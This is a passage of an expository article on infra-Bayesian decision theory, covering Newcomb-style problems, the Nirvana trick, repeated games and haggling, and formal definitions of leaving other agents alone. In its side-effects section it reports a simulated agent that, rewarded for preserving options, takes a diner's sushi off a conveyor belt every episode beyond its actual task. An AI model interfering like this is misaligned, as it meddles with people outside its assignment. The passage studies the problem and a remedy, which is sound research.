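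The definition has a weakness, because an agent can make hypotheses easier to learn by making them vaguer. The Knightian mixture of A and B, for example, is a single hypothesis on which either door may be the good one. Under this hypothesis each door guarantees 0, which is also the best possible guarantee if the agent cannot randomise. Regret is measured against the best guarantee, so the agent has zero regret whichever door it takes. By the definition, it has learnt the hypothesis perfectly, even if it stays in the wrong room forever.

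Aryal and colleagues also tested a milder hazard, which an agent can walk away from at any time. One arm of a bandit pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a classical mixture over which arm was better and a Knightian mixture over whether the world was safe or risky.

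When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian that knew the 99% figure, and both had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did far worse than a correctly informed Bayesian. Its median regret, measured against the best policy for someone who knew the true world, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian that chose the arm with the highest expected value. Each pull of the poorer arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent could not take into account that risky worlds were rare, because a Knightian mixture has no weights.

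## How does it deal with agents that predict it or meet it repeatedly?

In the story of Bob and Ingrid, Omega chose its question by working out how each of them would bet. Such an environment is policy-dependent, because it responds to what an agent would do as well as to what the agent actually does. When Daniel Filan introduced Kosoy on AXRP, he named these environments as one of the two problems that infra-Bayesianism tries to solve. The maximin rule needs an addition to handle them, because a set of beliefs wide enough to cover everything a predictor might do also covers cases in which the predictor is wrong, and those cases can distort the agent's choice.

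### The Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1 and an opaque box that holds either $10 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor called Omega put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. We assume for now that Omega never makes a mistake.

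An agent that cannot simulate Omega has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, so its set of beliefs includes both possible predictions. Depending on the prediction, one-boxing yields $10 or $0, and two-boxing yields $11 or $1. If the agent applies the maximin rule directly, it compares the worst cases, $0 and $1, and two-boxes. Omega predicted this, so the agent gets only $1. The agent rejected one-boxing because it could yield $0, but that happens only if Omega predicts two-boxing and the agent then one-boxes, which is impossible if Omega is never wrong.

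Kosoy and Appel remove such cases with the "Nirvana trick", which assigns the maximal reward to every history in which the agent's action contradicts the prediction.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Each policy's score is its minimum value, and the case in which Omega is wrong now has the largest possible value, so the score comes from the case in which Omega is right. The agent therefore takes only the opaque box, which scores 10, rather than both boxes, which score 1.

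The Nirvana reward serves to exclude histories that contradict themselves, and the agent doesn't expect to receive it. The reward has to be high. If contradictions earned the lowest possible reward instead, both policies would have the same worst case and the agent would be indifferent between them. An agent that assumed the best case would also one-box if contradictions earned the lowest reward, but it would have no guarantee about its payoff, which was the reason for using the maximin rule.

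*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* achieves the same result without a special reward. It uses losses, so the worst case is the highest expected loss, and it allows the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1. The environment's state includes a record of the policy Omega predicted, and the agent knows nothing about this record at the start of each round. If the agent acts against the record, the history stops and its probability disappears. The missing probability represents the chance of a logical contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss, so the worst case excludes contradictions whenever possible. An agent that has this model among its hypotheses and achieves low regret over many rounds of Newcomb's problem must come to one-box.

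### A test with an imperfect predictor

Real predictors make mistakes. Besides their bandit experiments, Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with the payoffs above and a predictor whose accuracy $\alpha$ ranged from 0.5 to 1. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of one-boxing. The predictor reads $p$ and predicts one-boxing with probability

$$q = p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$$

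If $\alpha = 1$, then $q = p$, and if $\alpha = 0.5$, the prediction is a coin toss that ignores the agent.

The opaque box contains $10q$ dollars on average, and the agent always takes it. With probability $1-p$ it also takes the extra dollar. Its expected reward is therefore

$$10q + (1-p) = p(20\alpha - 11) + 11 - 10\alpha$$

This rises with $p$ when $20\alpha$ is greater than 11, so the agent should always one-box if the accuracy is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every $p$ earns $5.50. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than guessing.

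In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose correctly on both sides of the threshold. This shows that the program finds the right maximum, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The agent began with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn from its observations. It also had no Knightian uncertainty about the predictor, so it didn't need the Nirvana trick. Any agent that maximised expected reward over policies with the same formula would have done as well.

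The result does separate this agent from a common type of learner, which estimates the value of each action from experience and shifts towards the action with the higher estimate. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and others that such learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning those that still look best once the environment has responded to them. One-boxing isn't ratifiable. While the learner mostly one-boxes, the opaque box is nearly always full, so when the learner occasionally tries two-boxing, it earns $11 instead of $10. It therefore two-boxes more often, and the box is empty more often. Once the box is nearly always empty, two-boxing earns $1 and one-boxing earns nothing, so the learner keeps two-boxing.

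Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death waits in whichever city he predicts his victim will flee to. Some versions require the agent to randomise.

### Is this evidential decision theory?

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In causal decision theory, an action's value depends on what it causes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the box, so the theory recommends two-boxing. In evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what the agent should expect after learning that it took that action. One-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, so this theory recommends it.

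One reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the Nirvana trick is just evidential decision theory in disguise. An evidential reasoner who gave no probability to wrong predictions would also compare 10 with 1. A reply conceded the point for Newcomb's problem but added that the two theories differ elsewhere. Aryal and colleagues go further and claim that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while an evidential agent misunderstands the causal structure. Their test can't establish this, because both agents make the same choice in it. Testing the claim requires problems in which the choices differ, and *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through two of them.

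In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But an owner with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and so loses an average of $990 to the blackmailer and $10,000 to termites, or $10,990 in total. An owner with a policy of refusing loses only the average of $10,000 to termites. An infra-Bayesian agent calculates the same expected losses for the two policies, so it refuses.

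In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential reasoners both refuse, since paying now brings them nothing. Infra-Bayesian agents pay because the constant $b$ in their updated a-measures stores the value of the branch that did not happen. If he predicted payment, $b$ is $5,000, which is $10,000 weighted by the probability of tails, and paying subtracts $50, which is $100 weighted by the probability of heads. If he predicted refusal, paying contradicts him and leads to Nirvana. Paying therefore guarantees an expected $4,950, while refusing guarantees nothing because he may have predicted it.

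| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian | Expected result of the infra-Bayesian policy and of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | $10 and $1 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | −$10,000 and −$10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | $4,950 and $0 |

These results answer the charge of disguise, but they count as successes only if we judge policies from before the coin toss or the letter. Someone who has seen heads and will never meet the predictor again loses $100 by paying. A reader who rejected dynamic consistency at the three-colour urn can deny that these results are successes for the same reason.

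A harder objection is that updateless decision theory, which also picks the policy that looked best before any observation, gives the recommended answer in all three problems with ordinary probabilities. The problems therefore support choosing policies over choosing actions, but they don't by themselves support using sets of distributions. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way for the agent to decide without a probability for the prediction or a model of how the predictor works. It can start from complete uncertainty about Omega and apply the same rule it uses for its ignorance of the weather.

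Kosoy has also described a formal analogy with one version of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows modal updateless decision theory considers statements of the form "if I take action $a$, I will get at least $u$", and takes the action for which it can prove the statement with the highest $u$. To find the counterpart, take any one-off decision in which the agent has a credal set over the possible states, and add an Omega who predicts the action. Let $\beta'$ be the enlarged set of beliefs, in which nothing is known about the prediction. Let $\Omega_a$ be the set of all distributions in which Omega predicts $a$, and let $R_u$ be the set of those in which doing what Omega predicts has an expected reward of at least $u$. The infra-Bayesian agent then chooses the action with the highest $u$ for which

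$$\beta' \cap \Omega_a \subseteq R_u$$

In logical terms, intersection means "and" and containment means "implies". The formula means that the agent's beliefs about the world, together with the assumption that Omega predicts $a$, imply a reward of at least $u$. In Newcomb's problem, assuming that Omega predicts one-boxing implies a reward of $10, and assuming that it predicts two-boxing implies a reward of $1.

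The Nirvana trick ensures that adding Omega to a problem never changes the best action. We can therefore read any one-off infra-Bayesian decision as a question about what follows from being an agent that acts in a certain way, even when there is no predictor. Kosoy checked this correspondence for credal sets and thought it probably held for infradistributions in general. The correspondence is an analogy because containment between sets takes the place of proof, and the agent doesn't search for proofs.

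### Predictions that nothing can contradict

The Nirvana trick fails if the agent never gets a chance to prove Omega wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing that box full. A good policy is to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. Omega predicts this and fills the box, and the agent earns $10.

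The agent's beliefs also include a case in which Omega wrongly predicts that it would two-box on seeing a full box. Omega then leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. This history contains no Nirvana, so it can be the worst case. The good policy therefore guarantees only $1, the same as always two-boxing. The agent is indifferent between the two policies, although the good policy would really earn $10 and always two-boxing would earn $1.

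This problem violates pseudocausality, which roughly requires that the environment not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. A small change satisfies the condition: Omega leaves the box empty only when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. An agent that would one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one is then sure to get $11. It could get less only if it saw an empty box, but it would then one-box, contradicting the prediction.

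Some restriction like this is reasonable, since for any way of making decisions we can invent an environment that penalises whoever uses it. But pseudocausality also excludes some ordinary situations, such as deterrence. If a threat of retaliation deters every attack, the attackers are responding to what the defender would do in a situation that never arises.

Occasional errors restore the condition. If Omega fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, then even an Omega that expects two-boxing will sometimes present a full box, and the agent will one-box and contradict the prediction. If the Nirvana reward is infinite, this small chance of receiving it is enough to stop the false prediction from being the worst case. If the reward is finite, it must be very large to work in a single round. The good policy is worth 0.99 × $1 plus 0.01 times the Nirvana reward under the false prediction, and $9.91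 under the correct one, so the Nirvana reward must exceed $892.

Repetition removes the need for such a large reward. A contradiction in any round ends the history, and the chance that $m$ false predictions in a row all go unexposed is $0.99^m$. The worst case can therefore include only a limited number of them before most of its probability is gone, and their effect on the average payoff shrinks as the number of rounds grows. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* has a similar theorem, in which pseudocausality is enough for an infra-Bayesian agent that faces the same problem many times to come close to the best possible result.

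### Betting on another agent's choices

Repeated dealings also give an agent evidence about others who are not predicting it. The bit sequence from the previous section, with even-numbered bits from a fair coin and odd-numbered bits from another agent, shows how much evidence an infra-Bayesian agent needs before it relies on someone else's behaviour. Suppose it may stake $1 on any bit being 1. It will bet on an even-numbered bit whenever it is offered better than even odds. On odd-numbered bits it is offered exactly even odds, and it has two hypotheses about them. The vague hypothesis places no constraint on these bits. Under the biased hypothesis, each is 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever came before. Let the biased hypothesis have prior weight $w$.

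If the agent can bet on only one odd-numbered bit, the bet gains at least $0.20 on average under the biased hypothesis and may lose $1 under the vague one. With weight $w$ on the biased hypothesis, the bet's score is $0.2w - (1-w)$, so the agent bets only if $w$ is above 5/6.

With 1,000 odd-numbered bits, the agent can be much less sure and still bet. One plan is to bet on 1 every time and stop for good after falling $10 behind. Under the vague hypothesis, the worst result is a loss of $10. Under the biased hypothesis, the chance of ever falling $10 behind is at most $(0.4/0.6)^{10}$, or about 1.7%, so the expected winnings are at least 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.983, or about $197. The plan scores $197w - 10(1-w)$, which is positive whenever $w$ is above about 5%. The other agent may try to exploit the plan by choosing 1 for a while and then switching to 0, but it can only win back what it has lost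 plus $10.

A Bayesian could instead replace the vague hypothesis with a fair coin. Her expected gain on each bet would then be 0.2 times the current weight of the biased hypothesis. Evidence can shrink that weight but never to zero, so she always expects a profit and keeps betting. An opponent who chooses 0 every time takes her $1,000. A Bayesian with a richer prior would notice the run of zeros, but as the first section showed, an opponent who can compute her prior can find a sequence that defeats it.

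Guessing the odd-numbered bits by coin toss would not help under the vague hypothesis, because that hypothesis includes an opponent who always chooses the opposite of the last toss. As with Ingrid's bets, a coin helps only if the other agent can't foresee or observe how it lands.

### Opponents and partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player wins what the other loses, so a competent opponent behaves like the adversary in the maximin formula. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players can randomise, the most that one can guarantee equals the least the other can hold them to, an amount called the value of the game. An agent that follows the maximin rule gets at least this value even if it knows nothing about its opponent, and no agent can get more against perfect play. The rule therefore gives up winnings only against weak opponents, and an agent with a hypothesis that describes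 their weakness can learn to exploit it, as it did with the odd-numbered bits.

The rule looks worse when the players have interests in common. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag takes two people to catch and is worth 4 to each. Hunting stag alone yields 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag has an expected value of $4q$, which exceeds 3 only if $q$ is above 3/4. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the lowest $q$ in its set of beliefs, so it hunts hare unless every $q$ in the set is above 3/4. If it believes that $q$ is between 0.6 and 1, stag guarantees an expected value of only 2.4. A Bayesian who used the middle of that range, 0.8, would value stag at 3.2 and hunt it. Two infra-Bayesian hunters who believe $q$ is between 0.6 and 1 would each get 3, when they could have had 4 by hunting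 stag together.

A partner who can predict the agent may change this. If the agent knows that its partner predicts its choice perfectly and copies it, the Nirvana trick excludes the case in which the agent hunts stag alone, so stag guarantees 4 and hare guarantees 3. Being predictable hurt Bob in his bets against Omega, but it helps when the other party wants to coordinate.

Repetition also allows more outcomes to be equilibria. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a proposal to compare Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents in repeated games, starts from the folk theorem of game theory. Roughly, if the players are patient, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. In a repeated stag hunt, the players could get 3 each, 4 each, or many payoffs in between. The maximin rule guarantees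 an agent 3, but the agent needs some further reason to try for 4.

Bayesian players may be able to learn such an equilibrium, although Nachbar's results about the grain of truth seemed to rule this out for most games. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every possible play. Under that weaker requirement, Bayesian learning of an equilibrium is consistent in an important class of games that includes coordination games such as the stag hunt, so infra-Bayesianism is not the only approach that might work there.

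### Several players who assume the worst

When every player reasons from the worst case, each must account for the others' caution. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) studies players who know which preferences the others might have but have no probabilities for them. Each possible set of preferences is called a type. An equilibrium assigns a plan to every type of every player so that no type can improve its own worst case by changing its plan. An equilibrium always exists if players can randomise, and finding one is in the same complexity class as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

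There are too many of these equilibria. In Nehama's example, two people want to meet at one of four places on a street, labelled LL, L, R and RR from left to right. Each prefers to meet near home, and neither knows where the other lives. Suppose the first person goes to LL or RR, depending on where home is. Wherever the second person goes, the worst case is that they don't meet. Under the maximin rule, going to LL, where they might meet, is therefore as good as going to L, where they can't. By Nehama's formula, more than 96% of combinations of deterministic plans are equilibria of this game, including some in which people walk to the far end of the street for no reason.

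His remedy, MINthenMAX, ranks actions by their worst outcome and breaks ties by their best one. The second person now goes to LL or RR, whichever is closer. Breaking ties by the second-worst outcome instead would make the choice depend on how finely one divides up the possibilities. Suppose action A yields 0 in one state and 3 in another, while action B yields 4 and 0. B has the better second-worst outcome. If we split the second state into two by adding an irrelevant detail, A yields 0, 3, 3 and B yields 4, 0, 0, so A now has the better second-worst outcome. Nehama proves that MINthenMAX is the most discriminating refinement of the maximin rule that ignores such details, treats all states alike and never prefers an action that is worse in every state.

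Nehama shows with a simple two-player game that the refinement sometimes leaves no equilibrium. It works better for trade. In one example, a buyer values an item at between 20 and 40 and a seller values it at between 10 and 30. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is at least the seller's, they trade at the average. With a single agreed price, such as 25, some buyers and sellers do better to stay out. Nehama finds an equilibrium with two prices, 15 and 35, in which everyone takes part. The buyer names 35 if they value the item at more than 35, and 15 otherwise. The seller names 15 if they value it at 15 or less, and 35 otherwise. Some trades that would suit both sides still don't happen. For example, a buyer who values the item at 30 names 15 and a seller who values it at 20 names 35, so there is no sale.

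An infra-Bayesian agent can also break these ties with its prior over imprecise hypotheses. If it gives any weight to a hypothesis under which the other person goes to LL with probability at least 10%, going to LL scores higher than going to L. The choice then depends on the prior, whereas Nehama wanted a rule for players who have no basis for choosing a prior.

Lee and Walrand (2009), in *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, ask whether players would choose to be pessimists in the first place. In their model, two players each adopt an attitude, optimistic or pessimistic, and then play a game in which neither knows the other's type. One of their examples has two firms that decide how much to produce, where the price falls as total output rises. A pessimistic firm assumes that its rival will produce as much as any of its types would, so it produces little itself. An optimistic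 firm assumes the reverse and produces more. Suppose unit costs can be anything from 0 to 0.3, each firm knows only its own cost, and both costs are in fact 0.1. Lee and Walrand's formulas then give these profits:

| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both pessimistic | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| First optimistic, second pessimistic | 0.109 | 0.066 |
| Both optimistic | 0.078 | 0.078 |

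Both firms do better when both are pessimists than when both are optimists, because pessimists produce less, which keeps the price up. But each firm gains by switching to optimism whatever the other does, so the choice of attitude is a prisoner's dilemma. Lee and Walrand prove that mutual pessimism is never an equilibrium when the two firms face the same range of costs.

The result depends on each player knowing the other's attitude before the game begins. Optimism is profitable partly because the rival anticipates it and cuts production. An infra-Bayesian agent could in principle account for this, since a rival who responds to its attitude is part of a policy-dependent environment, but it would need a hypothesis that describes the response. If it treats the rival's output as independent of its own policy, others who know that it is cautious can exploit it.

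### Haggling

The most developed proposal for infra-Bayesian agents that meet repeatedly combines caution with a kind of optimism. Hanna Gabor's post *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which expands a draft by Kosoy, describes a learning algorithm for players of an infinitely repeated game. Each player has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave, and a prior over the list. The value of a hypothesis is the payoff that the best policy can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. The player repeats these steps:

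1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Among those, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its prior weight.
4. Follow its best policy until an observation contradicts it, then start again.

The player assumes the worst within each hypothesis but tries the most promising hypothesis first. Machine learning researchers call this second principle an upper confidence bound.

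Gabor makes several simplifying assumptions. Players know their own rewards but need not know anyone else's. Hypotheses are "sharp", meaning they specify which actions the other players can take in each situation, without giving probabilities. A single observation can therefore refute a false hypothesis. Each player's list of hypotheses always includes one that allows anything to happen. No observation can refute it, so the player never runs out of hypotheses. Every hypothesis must also be resettable, meaning the player can always get back to its starting point. This excludes traps, such as a partner who defects forever after a single offence.

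Under these assumptions, Gabor proves that if some hypothesis $h$ on the list is true of the other players, the agent's payoff is at least

$$V(h,\gamma) - 3(1-\gamma)\,|H|\,N^2 R$$

Here $V(h,\gamma)$ is the value of $h$, $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses, $N$ is the largest number of states in any of them and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. As the agent becomes more patient, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the penalty disappears. The guarantee is for a single agent and holds however the other players choose their actions.

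So far there are only conjectures about what happens when everyone uses the algorithm. In the stag hunt above, the hypothesis that anything can happen has a value of 3, because the agent can always hunt hare. The agent will try every hypothesis with a value of 4 before it settles for 3. Gabor relies on what she calls password hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, if the agent plays a certain sequence of actions, its partner will from then on hunt stag for as long as the agent does. Most passwords fail, and the agent discards them. But if both hunters happen to finish a password in the same round, they both hunt stag, each sees the other doing so, and neither ever has a reason to stop. Gabor conjectures that in games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, the players will reach it with a probability that tends to 1 as their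 lists of hypotheses grow. The conjecture requires that the lists give enough weight to passwords and that the passwords vary enough in length.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the process looks more like bargaining. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3. Both players start with hypotheses in which they can earn 3, so both defect and find that they were wrong. They then move to hypotheses with lower payoffs and demand less. If their demands fall at about the same rate, they can meet near 2 each, and the players start to cooperate. If one player has somewhat fewer high-payoff hypotheses, it may end up always cooperating with a partner who sometimes defects. If it has far fewer, its demand soon drops to 1, and the likely result is permanent mutual defection. This is consistent with Gabor's conjecture that two players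 end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one of them receiving only the amount it could have guaranteed alone.

The proposal requires much less agreement in advance than the reflective oracles of the first section. The players may have different priors and hypotheses, but they must all use the same type of algorithm. Gabor calls this requirement the biggest obstacle to treating haggling as a natural result of good reasoning. A player whose demands fall more slowly can end up with the larger share, as long as the other's demands don't collapse.

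With three players, a Pareto-optimal outcome is no longer likely in every game. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. All three start by asking for 3 and lower their demands together. When Alice and Bob reach 2, they get what they ask for, so they stay there. The players receive 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 would have been better for all of them. Kosoy, who supervised the work and said her review of it was hardly impartial, called the argument for convergence "pretty informal" and wrote that it did not yet amount to a rigorous conjecture.

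## When is leaving other agents alone the best choice in the worst case?

Ingrid avoided Omega's trick questions by declining to bet, which was worth 0 to her whatever Omega did. Many dealings with other agents offer a similar way out. A person can refuse to lend to a stranger, a firm can stay out of a rival's market, and a country can keep out of its neighbour's civil war. When an agent can't give probabilities for how the others would react, the maximin rule often favours staying out. Whether it does depends on what staying out guarantees and on what counts as staying out.

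### What counts as leaving others alone

The simplest definition names one action, such as doing nothing, as the default. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a default to train artificial agents that don't cause needless damage. They call it the baseline policy, and they count a departure from it as interference if it serves any purpose other than the agent's current task. To test for this, they remove the reward for the task, so that only the extra rewards added by the designers remain. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the value that a policy $\pi$ then has in the starting state $s_0$, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, for some policy $\pi$,

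$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

The baseline need not be safe or wise. Krakovna and colleagues hold that if doing nothing ends badly, the agent did not cause the result. They leave open how to choose the baseline, which can be hard even when the baseline is inaction. For example, a driver who takes her hands off the wheel on a motorway is doing nothing, but few people would say she is leaving the other drivers alone.

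It also matters when the default starts. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Leaving the door open changes nothing compared with doing nothing from now on, but it breaks a vase compared with having done nothing from the start, because the door would have stayed shut. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the comparison with the start. Between people, this would mean that someone who has dug a hole in a footpath can't leave others alone just by walking away.

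Another approach is to consider which options an action leaves open. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes a method that preserves an agent's ability to pursue many randomly chosen goals, on the grounds that this will often preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even if nobody has yet managed to specify it.

On its own, however, the aim of preserving options can lead an agent to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. Once the sushi is eaten, no future task can involve it. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi off the belt in every episode, although its own task was only to reach a goal elsewhere in the room.

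The incentive can be strong, as in a two-state example where the world will pass irreversibly from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ unless the agent holds it at $x_0$. Let $F(i)$ be the probability that a future task requires state $x_i$. The agent does better by holding the world at $x_0$ whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it will let the change happen only if tasks that require $x_1$ are at least 100 times as likely as those that require $x_0$.

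Their remedy is to compare the agent's options with those it would have had under the baseline. Let $V_i(s)$ be $\gamma^n$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to complete future task $i$ from state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that the baseline would have produced by now. In a deterministic world, the agent gets credit for task $i$ equal to

$$\min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big)$$

The agent no longer gained anything by saving the sushi, because the diner would have eaten it under the baseline, so the agent stopped touching the dish. In a version that used a neural network to approximate the values, the agent interfered 0.05 times per episode, down from 0.64. So a definition based on options also needs a default.

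It also has to specify whose options count. These methods measure what the trained agent could do later, but whether the agent leaves the diner alone depends on what the diner can do. If we count other people's options instead, nearly every act removes some of them. Buying the last loaf in a shop, for example, takes an option from the next customer. Someone then has to decide which options matter and how much. The proof that the remedy removes incentives to interfere also covers only deterministic environments, which leaves out agents whose behaviour nobody can predict.

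Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposes a definition that doesn't need a list of options. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects his examples of boundaries, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a firewall and a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the world at each time $t$ into four parts. The viscera $V_t$ are the inside of a living system, the active boundary $A_t$ is the part through which it acts, the passive boundary $P_t$ is the part through which it perceives, and the environment $E_t$ is everything else. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the system without passing through its perceptions:

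$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\; E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much $E_t$ reveals about the system's next inner state and action beyond what its present state and perceptions reveal. Agg combines the values over time, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin. If a passer-by sees the result and decides to step left on heads and right on tails, infiltration is zero. If the stranger instead, without warning, shoves the passer-by left on heads and right on tails, one bit of information has crossed the boundary. Exfiltration is information that leaves the system other than through its actions, as when someone reads a person's mind.

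Leaving a system alone here means causing little or no infiltration. When there is no infiltration, a rule that depends only on the system's own state and perceptions can describe its behaviour perfectly. Critch allows some crossings by consent. If two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary as long as each opened its membrane by its own decision rule.

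Consent is hard to put into the formula, though. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the researcher known as davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a tumour removed. A machine that protected boundaries too zealously would stop the surgery. He thinks Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" could handle such cases but does not see how to fill in the mathematics. He also calls the formula's single global clock clearly inadequate. A reader adds that law and custom have to settle the boundaries of property or the sovereignty of towns.

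Low infiltration can also accompany serious harm, since a lie or a threat enters through the ears, which are a proper channel. According to a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, knowing that an attack can come only through the expected surface "doesn't help very much". The formula also requires a probability distribution over histories of the world, so infiltration depends on which histories are likely. In a town with no burglars, an unlocked house has zero infiltration, just like a locked one. An agent with a credal set has many such distributions, and Critch's definition doesn't specify which to use.

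The definitions disagree about some acts. Buying the last loaf reduces the next customer's options without crossing a boundary. Operating on an unconscious patient crosses a boundary and may greatly increase the patient's options. To apply the maximin rule, we need a particular action whose payoff we can compare with the payoffs of other actions, so the calculations below use a default action that leaves other agents the options they would have had anyway.

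### The condition for staying out

There appears to be no published theorem that derives non-interference from infra-Bayesianism. The maximin rule itself, however, implies a simple condition. Let $d$ be the default, $a$ any alternative, and $b$ what the others do, including how they react. Leaving others alone is optimal if its lower expectation is at least as high as that of every alternative:

$$\min_{\nu\in\kappa} E_\nu[r(d,b)] \;\ge\; \min_{\nu\in\kappa} E_\nu[r(a,b)] \quad \text{for every } a$$

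Suppose the default earns a fixed amount $c$ whatever the others do. Then the default is optimal if, for each alternative, at least one distribution in the set gives that alternative an expected payoff of $c$ or less. Different alternatives can fail under different distributions, as Ingrid's bets did.

If the agent can toss a coin whose outcome the others can't predict, the condition becomes stricter. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the default is then optimal only if a single distribution in the set makes every alternative earn $c$ or less. No distribution in Ingrid's set does this, so she would bet if she had a coin. When such a distribution exists, a Bayesian with that distribution as her prior would also be content to stay out. An agent with a coin therefore never stays out when every Bayesian with a prior from its set would get involved.

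The rule selects the default only if the default's guarantee is good enough, with no built-in preference for it. *Online discrete optimization in social networks in the presence of Knightian uncertainty* (2013) describes a different tendency, inertia, in which an agent keeps to its default until it gets a strong enough signal to leave. The economist Truman Bewley built inertia into another decision rule.

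Some uncertainty about other agents has no effect on the choice. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, call two policies of the other players strategically equivalent if the same responses are best against both. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on but not where they are going. In one of their games, player X earns 1 from action A if player Y chooses C or E, and 1 from action B if Y chooses D. All other combinations earn 0. If X knows Y will not choose D, A is best however Y divides its choices between C and E.

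When all the policies that an agent considers possible are equivalent in this way, its best response to each of them also has the best worst case and is best under any average of them. An agent following the maximin rule and a Bayesian with any prior over those policies would therefore choose the same response. Lauffer and colleagues note that in a fully decentralised task, where an agent needs to know nothing about the others to choose well, this holds for every policy the others could follow. Even complete Knightian uncertainty about the others then gives the agent no reason for caution.

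### How much doubt is enough?

Two of a shopkeeper's customers are quarrelling, and she wonders whether to mediate. If she stays out, her ordinary business earns 4, whatever they do. If she steps in, her best guess is that they will make up and she will earn 10, but they might both turn on her, and at worst she would lose 20.

She doesn't fully trust her best guess $P$. She gives it a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and leaves the remaining $\varepsilon$ wholly unspecified. Statisticians call this ε-contamination, and her credal set is

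$$\kappa = \{(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q : Q \text{ is any distribution}\}$$

An infra-Bayesian agent gets the same set from a classical mixture that gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a hypothesis that is exactly $P$ and weight $\varepsilon$ to one under which anything can happen.

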